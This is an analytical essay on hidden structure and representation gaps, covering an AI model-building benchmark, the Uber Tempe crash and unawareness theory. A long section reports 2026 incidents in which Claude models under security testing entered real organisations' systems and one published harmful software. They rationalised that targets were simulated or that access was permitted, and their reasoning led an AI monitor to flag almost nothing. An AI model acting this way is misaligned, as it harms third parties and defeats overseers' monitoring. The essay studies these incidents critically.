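One of the 80 systems is a small ecosystem in which the agent can measure two populations over time and set a feed rate. The description mentions that some signals may be uninformative and that resource conditions may matter, but leaves out the two hidden resources. Each resource feeds one population, and the other population uses it up, so the populations compete only through the resources.

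The agent has 243 units to spend. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful of the nine models, bought these experiments:

| Experiment | Price | Number bought |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 2 | 1 |
| Run from chosen starting populations | 3 | 5 |
| Sudden change to one population | 6 | 2 |
| One population held at a fixed level | 8 | 4 |
| Run at a different feed rate | 10 | 2 |
| Run from a wider range of starting populations, up to three times as long | 14 | 4 |
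| Exact value of one hidden variable at one moment | 15 | 7 |

They cost 242 units, of which the readings of hidden variables took 105. A request for a hidden variable that does not exist returns nothing, so an agent can pay to learn how many there are. Once GPT-6 Astra had established that there were two, it fitted models with one resource and with two side by side, and submitted one with two. Its equation for the first resource was

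dr/dt = A·u − (h + v·x + p·z)·r,

where r is the amount of the resource, u the feed rate, x and z the two populations, and the other letters coefficients. The feed adds to the resource. The terms in brackets are the rates at which the resource disappears by itself and through each population.

Agents write the equations, and a common fitting program finds the coefficients for all of them. It searches for the values that minimise the training error

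L = (1/N) Σ [(ŷ − y)/s]²,

where y is a measurement, ŷ the value that the agent's program predicts, s the typical size of that signal and N the number of measurements. The search begins from six sets of coefficients, one of which the agent may supply, and makes up to 60 evaluations from each. The agents cannot run code of their own, so the fitting program's output is the only numerical feedback they get on a hypothesis.

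An agent may submit several programs, but only the last one counts. Ji and colleagues test it on conditions outside the ordinary range, on interventions such as holding a population fixed, and on longer runs, which for the ecosystem last ten times the standard time. For each group of tests, they divide the program's error by the system's variation, and the program passes if its worst group scores below 0.1. For systems that behave randomly, they compare the predicted and true distributions instead. GPT-6 Astra's ecosystem program passed with a score of 0.091, even though it has both populations depleting both resources. Four of the nine models solved this system.

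The researchers accepted a system only if its true program passed the same tests when fitted to data from experiments that the budget allowed. In most subject areas, they also discarded systems whose equations matched one of 300 well-known laws, so that an agent could not succeed by recognising a textbook model.

### Sorting 490 failures

Each of the nine models investigated all 80 systems, and 490 of the 720 investigations failed. For every investigation, Ji and colleagues fitted the true program's coefficients to the measurements the agent had collected.

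| True structure fitted to the agent's own measurements | Failed investigations | Successful investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Passed from random starting values | 268 (55%) | 140 (61%) |
| Passed only from the true values | 180 (37%) | 84 (37%) |
| Measurements did not settle the coefficients | 42 (9%) | 6 (3%) |

In 268 failures, the right structure would have been enough, given the agent's own data and the ordinary fitting effort. Adding the missing variable would therefore have fixed these failures, as long as "variable" covers everything in the structure. In another 42 failures, the agent lacked information. The other 180 needed both the right structure and better starting values, so they belong with the errors that need both remedies. But 37 per cent of the successes fall in the same category, so poor starting values did not always stop an agent. It could supply better ones or write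 a different program that was easier to fit.

To test whether the failures came from too little computation, the researchers refitted 248 failing programs from 40 of the systems, using 24 starts with up to 200 evaluations each, about 13 times the usual effort. None passed. The extra effort helped only a little even when the model was correct. On one standard set of experiments, the true structure passed on 24 of these 40 systems with the usual effort and on 26 with the extra effort. Still, if the extra effort had fixed the failing programs at the same rate, two in 16, about 30 of the 248 would have passed.

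Swapping data between agents leads to a similar conclusion without using the true program. On systems that GPT-6 Astra had solved, Ji and colleagues fitted its structure to the measurements of agents that had failed, and that structure passed in 193 of 210 cases. When they fitted the failing agents' structures to GPT-6 Astra's measurements, 11 of 197 passed, so better data alone would seldom have helped those agents.

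### Right variables, wrong relations

A structure includes variables and the relations between them, and hidden variables seem at first to be the main difficulty. In deterministic changing systems, excluding networks because all their parts are measured, the agents solved 71 per cent of investigations with no hidden variable, 23 per cent with at least one, and 12 per cent with two or more.

To measure how much of this came from hiding the variables, Ji and colleagues reran 18 of the systems with an extra signal for every hidden variable and no other change. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash then solved 17 of 72 investigations (24 per cent), up from 8. The same four models solved 75 per cent of their investigations of comparable systems that never had hidden variables, so the systems with hidden variables must be harder in other ways too. Including the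 right number of hidden variables did not help by itself. In the original runs of these 18 systems, 69 of the nine models' final programs had the right number, and 8 of those passed, compared with 11 in the other 93 investigations.

A network of twelve nodes shows what can go wrong when nothing is hidden. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek both found all 16 influences between the nodes. For the fourth node they wrote:

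DeepSeek: dx₄/dt = −a·x₄ + w·u·(x₅ + x₈ − 2x₄) + c₄

GPT-6 Astra: dx₄/dt = a·x₄ − b·x₄³ + g·u·[tanh(x₅ − x₄) + k·tanh(x₈ − x₄)] + h

Both equations make node 4 depend on nodes 5 and 8. In DeepSeek's equation, a neighbour's pull grows in proportion to the difference between the two nodes. GPT-6 Astra's equation uses tanh, which levels off, so the pull has a limit. On the hidden tests, DeepSeek's program had an error of 0.97 and GPT-6 Astra's had an error of 0.094. DeepSeek's program has a representation gap even though no variable is missing from it. If Wu is right about how KataGo counts liberties, KataGo makes the same kind of error when it misjudges rings.

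Of the 374 final programs with exactly the true set of variables and influences, 47 per cent passed, compared with 17 per cent of the 318 without it. The right variables and influences therefore help a great deal, but they are often not enough. An agent does not need to find the true equations to pass. Only 6 of the 230 passing programs contained the same terms as the true program, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. These models were adequate by the standard of Ord and colleagues.

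Giving an agent a correct relation from elsewhere also helps. Ji and colleagues built pairs of systems that shared one mechanism, which acted on different variables in each. Agents with a correct program for the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. A correct program made no clear difference on a control system that lacked the mechanism. GraphCast's forecast of the Dubai storm is a similar case.

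### Good fits that hide the fault

Some of the systems include one or two extra signals that carry only noise or an altered copy of a real signal. The agents' instructions include a warning about these signals, and the tests don't cover them, but 115 of the 127 final programs for such systems still modelled at least one. In another ecosystem, the third signal was a delayed copy of the second population. DeepSeek submitted four programs for it and used every hidden variable in them to reproduce the delay, so none was left to represent the resources that decided the outcome.

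DeepSeek's last program for this ecosystem had a training error 76 per cent lower than its first, but its test error rose from 0.29 to 126. The first program had held the second population, b, in check with the term −0.054b³. The last one had no such term, and at the lowest feed rate it reduced to

db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b².

When b is below 0.427/0.441, or about 0.97, the first term is larger and the population shrinks. Above that value, the population grows without limit. DeepSeek's runs at that feed rate never reached 0.97, so its data contained no sign of the fault. One hidden test used a feed rate with a threshold of 1.8 and started the population at about 7.3.

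Agents often chose a revision that fitted the training data better but predicted worse. In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, the final program did worse on the hidden tests than an earlier one. Ji and colleagues examined 48 of these in which both programs were based on the same data, and in 35 the final program had the lower training error. The decline turned a pass into a failure in only 7 of the 720 investigations.

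An agent's choice of experiments can also hide a gap in its model. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith et al., 2026) gave agents up to 16 rounds of experiments in each of 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws of motion. In one world, the force between two particles alternates between attraction and repulsion. Claude Opus 4.7 solved it in one run because it noticed the velocities oscillating and then measured for longer. In another run, which differed only in its random seed, it guessed from the early motion that the force was steady. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, in which the alternation does not show, and confidently submitted the wrong law.

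Wiemann and colleagues conclude from cases like this that too little experimentation caused most failures, whereas Ji and colleagues found that their agents usually had enough data. Both could be right, because the tests use different systems. But Ji and colleagues checked by fitting the true structure to the data, while Wiemann and colleagues relied on reading the agents' work and had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the failed runs, including its own.

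### More thinking and stronger models

Refitting a program changes only its coefficients, while an agent that reasoned for longer might write different equations. A missing resource is a representation gap in the program that describes the ecosystem, but the language model that wrote the program may well have had information about hidden resources and not used it. The physicist who left out Jupiter was in a similar position. Ji and colleagues ran all nine language models only at their highest reasoning setting, so their results cannot show how much additional reasoning would help.

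GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each made two further attempts at 20 of the systems. Of the 40 further attempts that followed a failed first attempt, 12 succeeded. For DeepSeek and Gemini, tested on all 80 systems, 16 of 250 such attempts succeeded. Each attempt used the same language model, so where a later attempt succeeded, the model could already write an adequate program but had not done so the first time. The further attempts also involved new measurements, so extra computation was not the only change. For the stronger models, a fair share of the failures are therefore closer to a compute shortage than the refitting results suggest. In practice, an agent would also have to recognise which of its attempts was right without access to the hidden tests.

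The opposite error also occurs. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) deals with POMDPs, environments that an agent can see only in part.

In that paper, a language model wrote the rules of each environment as a program. For the Four Rooms environment, 40 of 49 programs matched the true rules exactly, yet agents planning with such programs earned a return of only 0.049, when the best possible was 0.639. These agents had the right world model but had trouble planning and keeping track of where they were.

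Stronger AI models are better at building models. The third column of this table gives the failures in which the true structure passed when fitted to the agent's own data from random starting values.

| Model | Solved, of 80 | Failures with enough data | Cut off at a length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 18 of 32 (56%) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 22 of 42 (52%) | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 29 of 56 (52%) | 7 |
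| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 31 of 57 (54%) | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 34 of 57 (60%) | 40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 34 of 58 (59%) | 20 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 31 of 62 (50%) | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 33 of 63 (52%) | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 36 of 63 (57%) | 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1, and Claude's lead over the rest, are unlikely to be due to chance, but the other seven models are too close to rank. The two also led on the 35 systems with hidden variables, where GPT-6 Astra solved 16, Claude solved 13 and no other model solved more than 10. Of the 64 systems without random behaviour, GPT-6 Astra alone solved 39, while a set of conventional methods for finding equations, including neural networks, together solved 14. For every model, 50 to 60 per cent of failures occurred despite enough data.

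Careless mistakes explain little of the difference. GPT-6 Astra and Claude together solved 52 more systems than Gemini and Kimi, and Ji and colleagues calculate that fewer such mistakes could account for at most 8 of them. In one system, Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek all left out the lines that connect the experimental settings to the program, so their predictions did not depend on the settings. Claude found the omission by testing a minimal example and went on to solve the system. Kimi attributed the problem to the fitting program and submitted a constant.

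Length limits make some of the scores hard to interpret. Qwen reached its context or output limit in 40 of its 80 investigations, and it might have solved more systems with a higher limit. Across all models, 14 of the 86 investigations that ended at a limit succeeded. Gemini never reached a limit and still solved only 17 systems, though it used little more than half of its experiment budget on average.

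Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models from before GPT-6 Astra and saw large gains between neighbouring versions. GPT-5.4 passed about 1 per cent of their worlds on a single attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed 22 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 26 per cent on one attempt and 50 per cent within five. To pass, a model had to give an accurate law and a correct explanation, and another Claude model judged the explanation. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions overall, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while Claude's kept improving up to 16. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine the numbers in it.

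How an agent stores and checks its hypotheses can matter too. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that records what it learns about an unknown environment as programs instead of prose notes, and keeps testing them. The agent solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a test in which the player must discover hidden rules. Even the strongest models still do worse than people on tests of this kind, according to *Schema*.

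### What the agents could already name

In the test by Ji and colleagues, the agents could express every true model because the researchers built the systems from the same language they gave the agents. That language has a fixed list of functions and a keyword for declaring hidden variables. It is broad enough to express 362 of the 368 well-known scientific models that the researchers checked. An agent may not even need the exact function, since 105 of the 230 passing programs lacked some function in the true program and had no exact substitute for it. But the test cannot show what an agent would do if the language could not express the relation that mattered.

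The agents also had reason to ask whether any hidden variables existed, because the price list showed that they could buy a reading of one. Other tests differ in how much information they give the agent. In *ACED-Bench* (2026), the agent receives the variables' names, descriptions and units and has to find out how the variables cause one another. In a chemistry test described in *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), the agent is offered seven variables and must discover which of them matter. *CausalGame* (2026) gives the agent records of drones that survived, so the agent has to allow for the missing drones as well as for hidden causes and faulty measurements.

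Wiemann and colleagues tell their agents that the laws of physics may be unfamiliar but do not hint that some particles may be invisible. One of their worlds has 20 visible particles and 10 hidden ones that also exert a pull, as dark matter does in astronomy. In one run, GPT-5.5 explained the extra pull as a "smooth central trap", a force drawing everything towards the middle. Its law failed on prediction and its explanation scored 2 out of 10. A smooth force can at best imitate the average pull of the hidden particles, and adjusting its strength would not have revealed them. Even the strongest models failed to solve this world and others with important hidden structure.

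## Two kinds of accident: a self-driving car and AI agents in misconfigured tests

Researchers can add the missing structure to a simulated system and run it again, but a real accident happens once, usually involves several faults, and leaves investigators able only to estimate what would have happened without one of them. Two well-documented cases still show different ways of overlooking something. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road. Its software had no adequate way to represent her movement. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, even though they could represent the possibility that their targets were real and some had written it down.

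### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit street where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's records. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of what the software did.

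The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was usually to continue along the lane.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
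|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

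The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour in the right-hand lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass the woman on her right. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and the software registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

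### A person who kept becoming a new object

Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. The woman had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before the impact and was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before it, yet the software never predicted that she would cross the road.

More computation would not have helped, because a faster computer would have followed the same rule. The software did not record that the object it now classified as a bicycle was the same one it had classified as a vehicle a moment earlier. With her earlier positions, it would have had more than four seconds of evidence about her movement by the time it registered the emergency. That would probably have helped, but it might not have been enough, because at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds the software did have a brief record of her movement and still predicted that she would follow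 the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

The design also did not account for jaywalking. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, though it could still predict that they would cross if it continuously classified them as pedestrians and measured their speed. Adding a crossing goal would therefore have helped only if the software had first recognised the woman as a pedestrian.

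The NTSB is not entirely consistent about why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. One passage attributes the misclassification to the absence of a crosswalk and the software's lack of any allowance for jaywalkers. Another says the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to jaywalk. If the first explanation is right, the software in effect could not classify anyone in her position as a pedestrian, which is a representation gap. If the second is right, it had the correct category and picked the wrong one. We cannot tell from the timeline whether more processing of the same sensor data would have corrected that mistake.

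The software assumed that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. This was unjustified, because an object the software could not identify might still move. Without that assumption, the class could have allowed for things that the designers had not thought of.

Uber knew about jaywalking but, like the physicist who left out Jupiter, omitted it from the car's model, and it relied on the operator to compensate. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training prepared them for it.

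### A correct warning and no braking

At 1.2 seconds, the software correctly identified an imminent collision. The car was moving at 43.2 miles an hour, or 19.3 metres per second, and its recorded speeds imply that it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, the distance needed to stop is

v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

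The car could therefore no longer stop in time within Uber's braking limit, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to soften a collision. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the same arithmetic, braking immediately at the limit would have cut the impact speed to less than 20 miles an hour. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so even with immediate braking the impact speed would have been roughly 30 to 35 miles an hour.

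At this point, the fault lay in the rule that turned a prediction into an action. A faster computer would not have shortened the fixed delay, and the software already had the variable it needed.

That rule may have mattered as much as the bad predictions. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. In 17 versions the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result with a real car and a moving dummy. The representation gap helps explain why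 Uber's software recognised the danger so late, but she might still have survived if the car had braked as soon as the software recognised it. As with the lithium at Bravo, finding something missing from a model does not show how much of the outcome it caused.

### The company and the operator

Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In autumn 2017 Uber also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. Uber was therefore aware that operators might not watch the road, but it rarely checked the videos that would have shown how often their attention lapsed.

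The operator in Tempe was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Her error was a lack of observation, since neither more thought nor a new concept would have revealed a pedestrian she was not looking at.

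Uber resumed testing in December 2018, with two people in each car and a top speed that it later gave as 25 miles an hour. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross at any point on the road, and no longer delayed braking. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. When Uber simulated the accident with a version from September 2018, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation does not show which repair would have been enough. The 50,000 earlier trips had not produced these repairs, so engineers had to write them.

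### AI agents with a false premise

The agents in the 2026 incidents had a different problem. The relevant concept was available to them, but they started from false information.

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in a later assessment.

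In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information there. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block such activity.

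| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Treated them as part of the exercise, with rare doubts | Tried eight times to abandon the task, and entered a third party's system |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | Published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems |
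| Internal research model | Investigated whether the internet was real and decided it was a replica | Entered outside systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company |

All four models could therefore represent the possibility that they were attacking outsiders, although the early version of Opus 4.6 raised it in only about 1 per cent of its passages of reasoning. Unlike the first pump controller, they could have learned the truth from more evidence.

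In one replay of its run, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real, which is odds of 1 to 19. Two independent observations, each five times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one, would raise the odds to 25 to 19, or 57 per cent. But as in the pump example, even a 5 per cent chance of harm is reason enough to stop if the harm is more than 20 times as large as the gain. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, Mythos 5 instead lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent, or less.

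### Misinformed, or unwilling to change its conclusion?

Anthropic first said that the models mostly held a false belief about their environment, and that the test set-up was largely to blame. If so, the error was a variable with the wrong value, like the mistaken units on the Mars mission, and accurate information would have corrected it. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The longer assessment then withdrew the strong claims about what the models had believed, because those claims relied on what the models wrote.

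The best evidence for the change comes from showing separate copies of each model the same observations, one at a time. Copies of Mythos 5 judged 79 per cent of the observations to come from real systems, whereas in the original run the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its steps. For the internal model, which had examined the question more carefully, the figures were 66 per cent for the copies and 31 per cent for the original run. Both models could interpret the evidence, but what had come before in the run changed how they read it.

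More computation was not an obvious remedy, because a copy given a single observation did better than a model that had been working for hours. The internal model used about 50,000 tokens deciding whether the internet was real, ran experiments, and concluded that someone had built a replica of all of it. It reached the same wrong conclusion in 75 per cent of replays of that deliberation. A perfect replica would look exactly like the original, so the model could take each realistic detail as a sign of a good copy. It had also seen a few things that did seem artificial, such as implausibly fast replies.

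Anthropic also edited the record of Mythos 5's run at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the harmful software, and let it continue from there. In 88 per cent of replays with added evidence that the system was real, the model wrote that its target might be real, up from about 11 per cent. It still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. A false premise alone cannot explain this result, because the model had just questioned the premise. It may have raised the possibility and then dismissed it again, or it may have gone ahead regardless of it.

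A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet had much more effect. With that line added, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Accurate, unambiguous information could therefore change what the model did, but the possibility of real harm was not enough.

It is still unclear whether the model privately recognised that its target was real. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal signals into sentences. In 44 of the 234 steps in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's output described something as real. Such tools can invent content, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the question was labelled as a private note and 13 per cent otherwise, so its answers depended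 partly on who it was told would read them.

A follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the office of US Representative Casar, makes the same point. It quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 had correctly identified what publishing the software would mean in a real environment, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The letter's senders had asked for evidence beyond the transcripts to rule out this kind of reasoning. They also point out that the earliest incident in Anthropic's reply had gone undetected for about three months.

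The figures from the replays also have limits, because they come from the company that developed the models and other AI models graded many of the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

### The question of permission

Opus 4.7 had correctly worked out that its target was a real company. When researchers interrupted replays of the attack to ask, it said so 89 per cent of the time. But it also said 75 per cent of the time that it had permission, usually assuming that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. The fictional target had nearly the same name as the real company, which made the mistake easier to make.

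| Information added to the replay | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Information about permission made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, because the model already accepted that it was. Yet the model raised ownership or permission in its own reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of replays. When researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not allowed.

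The replays show that the model had the concept and could apply it, but it rarely did so without a prompt. If longer reasoning would have led it to raise the question itself, the omission was due to too little computation. The replays don't establish whether it would have, because the researchers' questions gave the model a hint as well as a chance to think.

The internal model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it seemed in July, when Anthropic cautiously took it as a sign that newer models respond better. When researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. But in replays where the instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four steps of discovering that its original target had gone offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to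 give up in its own run, but a fault in the test set-up prevented it.

Another incident gives further reason to doubt that the false statement about internet access is a complete explanation. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. Anthropic confirmed the access but had not finished its analysis, so it is unclear from the published account what the model thought it was allowed to do.

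### Correcting a premise

Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted bounds. It has since built simulated tasks of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. The newer models are evidently less willing to act on such a belief. But the belief was correct in these tasks, unlike in the incidents, so the results are hard to apply to the incidents and don't measure how often the models would act on the belief when it was false.

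A false premise can also mislead a system that is checking the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, read the record of Mythos 5's run and flagged only about 1 per cent of its actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions, so it could recognise the danger from the actions alone.

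Anthropic now advises testers to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than tell the model it has no access. An instruction still applies if someone connects the test to the internet by mistake, when a claim of no access would be false. Uber's software had no way to use such an instruction. Instructions can also become less effective as an agent keeps working. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope immediately before its next step, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and that step, it stopped in 40 per cent. The original runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a boundary stated only at the start may need repeating.

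## Agents that begin unaware of some of their options

Economists and logicians distinguish being unsure about a possibility from lacking the concept of it, which they call unawareness. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. The disease had never occurred to her, so she could not give it a probability or order a test for it, as she could for measles. If a colleague had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, but the question would have made her aware of it.

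### Why a list of possible worlds leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually describe what an agent knows with a state space, a list of all the ways the world might be. An event is a set of these states, and in the usual version an agent knows an event if it holds in every state that he considers possible. Dekel and colleagues asked whether such a model can include someone who is unaware of something. One of their examples is a man who has a house built without foreseeing that the city might forbid his driveway. They make three assumptions about unawareness, which for this man come to the following:

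- If he is unaware of the ban, he does not know of it, and he does not know that he does not know.
- He can never know that he is unaware of this ban in particular.
- If he is unaware of the ban, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Let U stand for "he is unaware of the ban", and suppose U is true. Since he is unaware of his own unawareness, he does not know that he does not know U. But he can never know U, so "he does not know U" is true in every state on the list, and he fails to know it. This is impossible in the usual models, where he knows whatever is true in all the states he considers possible. So U cannot be true, and the same argument shows that he is aware of everything.

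Weakening the assumptions about knowledge hardly helps. Even if we assume only that anyone who is aware of a claim knows that it implies itself, Dekel and colleagues prove that someone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. They trace the problem to using the same list of states for the modeller's description of the world and the agent's. They suggest giving the agent a less complete list, in which "the city forbids the driveway" is neither true nor false. The pump example also needs two lists, because the engineer's distinguishes warm days from cold days and the first controller's does not.

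Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, object that the 1998 paper's proof applies the three assumptions in every state, including states that only describe what the agent imagines. They build a standard model with three states. In the state that represents the real situation, the assumptions hold and the agent is unaware of one thing but not of everything, so the theorem proves less than the 1998 paper's title claims. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) also disputes the claim that an unaware agent never knows that he does not know.

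Whether a standard model works depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. They argue that standard models may fail for one of these, which is probably conceiving, but see no such obstacle for the other two. An agent that can conceive of "it is cold and the pump is running" presumably has the concept of cold, and they prove that a standard model cannot satisfy this principle and a similar one for negation while allowing partial unawareness. Claude Opus 4.7 could reason about permission when researchers asked it to but rarely raised the subject, which is a failure to attend. The first pump controller cannot conceive of temperature because it has no concept of it.

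### Reserving probability for the unimagined

An obvious fix is for the agent to reserve some probability for "something I have not thought of". Dekel and colleagues accept that an agent can know it is unaware of something, as long as it does not know what. The physicists of 1946 included such a caveat, and Ord and colleagues' formula expresses one as a number.

Suppose the first pump controller reserves a probability q for an unimagined cause that would make the pump fail today. Its estimate of the failure rate becomes

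0.0149 × (1 − q) + q.

This passes the limit of 5 per cent when q is about 3.6 per cent. With a smaller reserve the controller runs the pump every day, including the cold ones. With a larger reserve it never runs the pump and earns nothing, although running it every day would earn 256 a year. The reserve is the same each morning, so no value of q makes the controller stop only on cold days.

Reserving some probability for "something else" can still help the controller notice that its model is wrong. Bayes' rule can change the weight of "something else" only if that hypothesis gives some probability to what happens. Suppose it starts with a weight of 1 per cent and treats every number of failures in ten days, from none to ten, as equally likely. If five failures then occur in ten days, the odds become more than 5,000 to one in favour of "something else" over the single-rate model. The controller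 now has good reason to stop the pump and call an engineer, but no reason to suspect the cold rather than the oil, and its forecast for the next day comes from an arbitrary guess. If the cold days come one at a time, the failures look like ordinary chance and the controller never notices a problem.

The controller also cannot use the reserve to work out how much effort to put into finding the missing cause. Learning about temperature would be worth about 33 a year to the controller, the difference between 256 and 289, but it would need to know what temperature does to calculate that figure.

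### An agent that can search for new actions

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a series of choices. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy here has the highest long-run average reward.

An agent can learn a good policy without knowing the probabilities or rewards in advance. The RMAX algorithm does this by assuming that any action the agent has not tried enough earns the highest possible reward, which leads the agent to try every action worth trying. But RMAX needs the full list of actions at the start.

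*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) describes an agent that initially knows only some of its actions and has an additional action called "explore". Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. The chance that it does is D(j, t), where j is the number of actions still undiscovered and t counts the attempts since the last discovery. For someone looking for the power button on a new phone, the chance rises with each failure because there is less surface left to search. A mathematician who has failed for years to find a proof may expect the chance to fall. The chance stays constant for random trials from a fixed set of possibilities.

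The agent must suspect that its list of actions is incomplete, or it would have no reason to explore. Unknown states cause less trouble than unknown actions in this model, because an agent that happens to reach an unknown state can try its known actions there.

### When the search is sure to succeed

If one action is missing, the chance of never finding it is

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × (1 − D(1, 3)) × …

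If no single attempt is certain to succeed, this product is zero when the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … is infinite and positive when it is finite. Halpern and colleagues show that whether the agent can learn depends on the same sum. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX comes as close to the best policy as required, with as high a probability as required. If the sum is finite and a missing action would improve on the best known policy, no algorithm can guarantee this.

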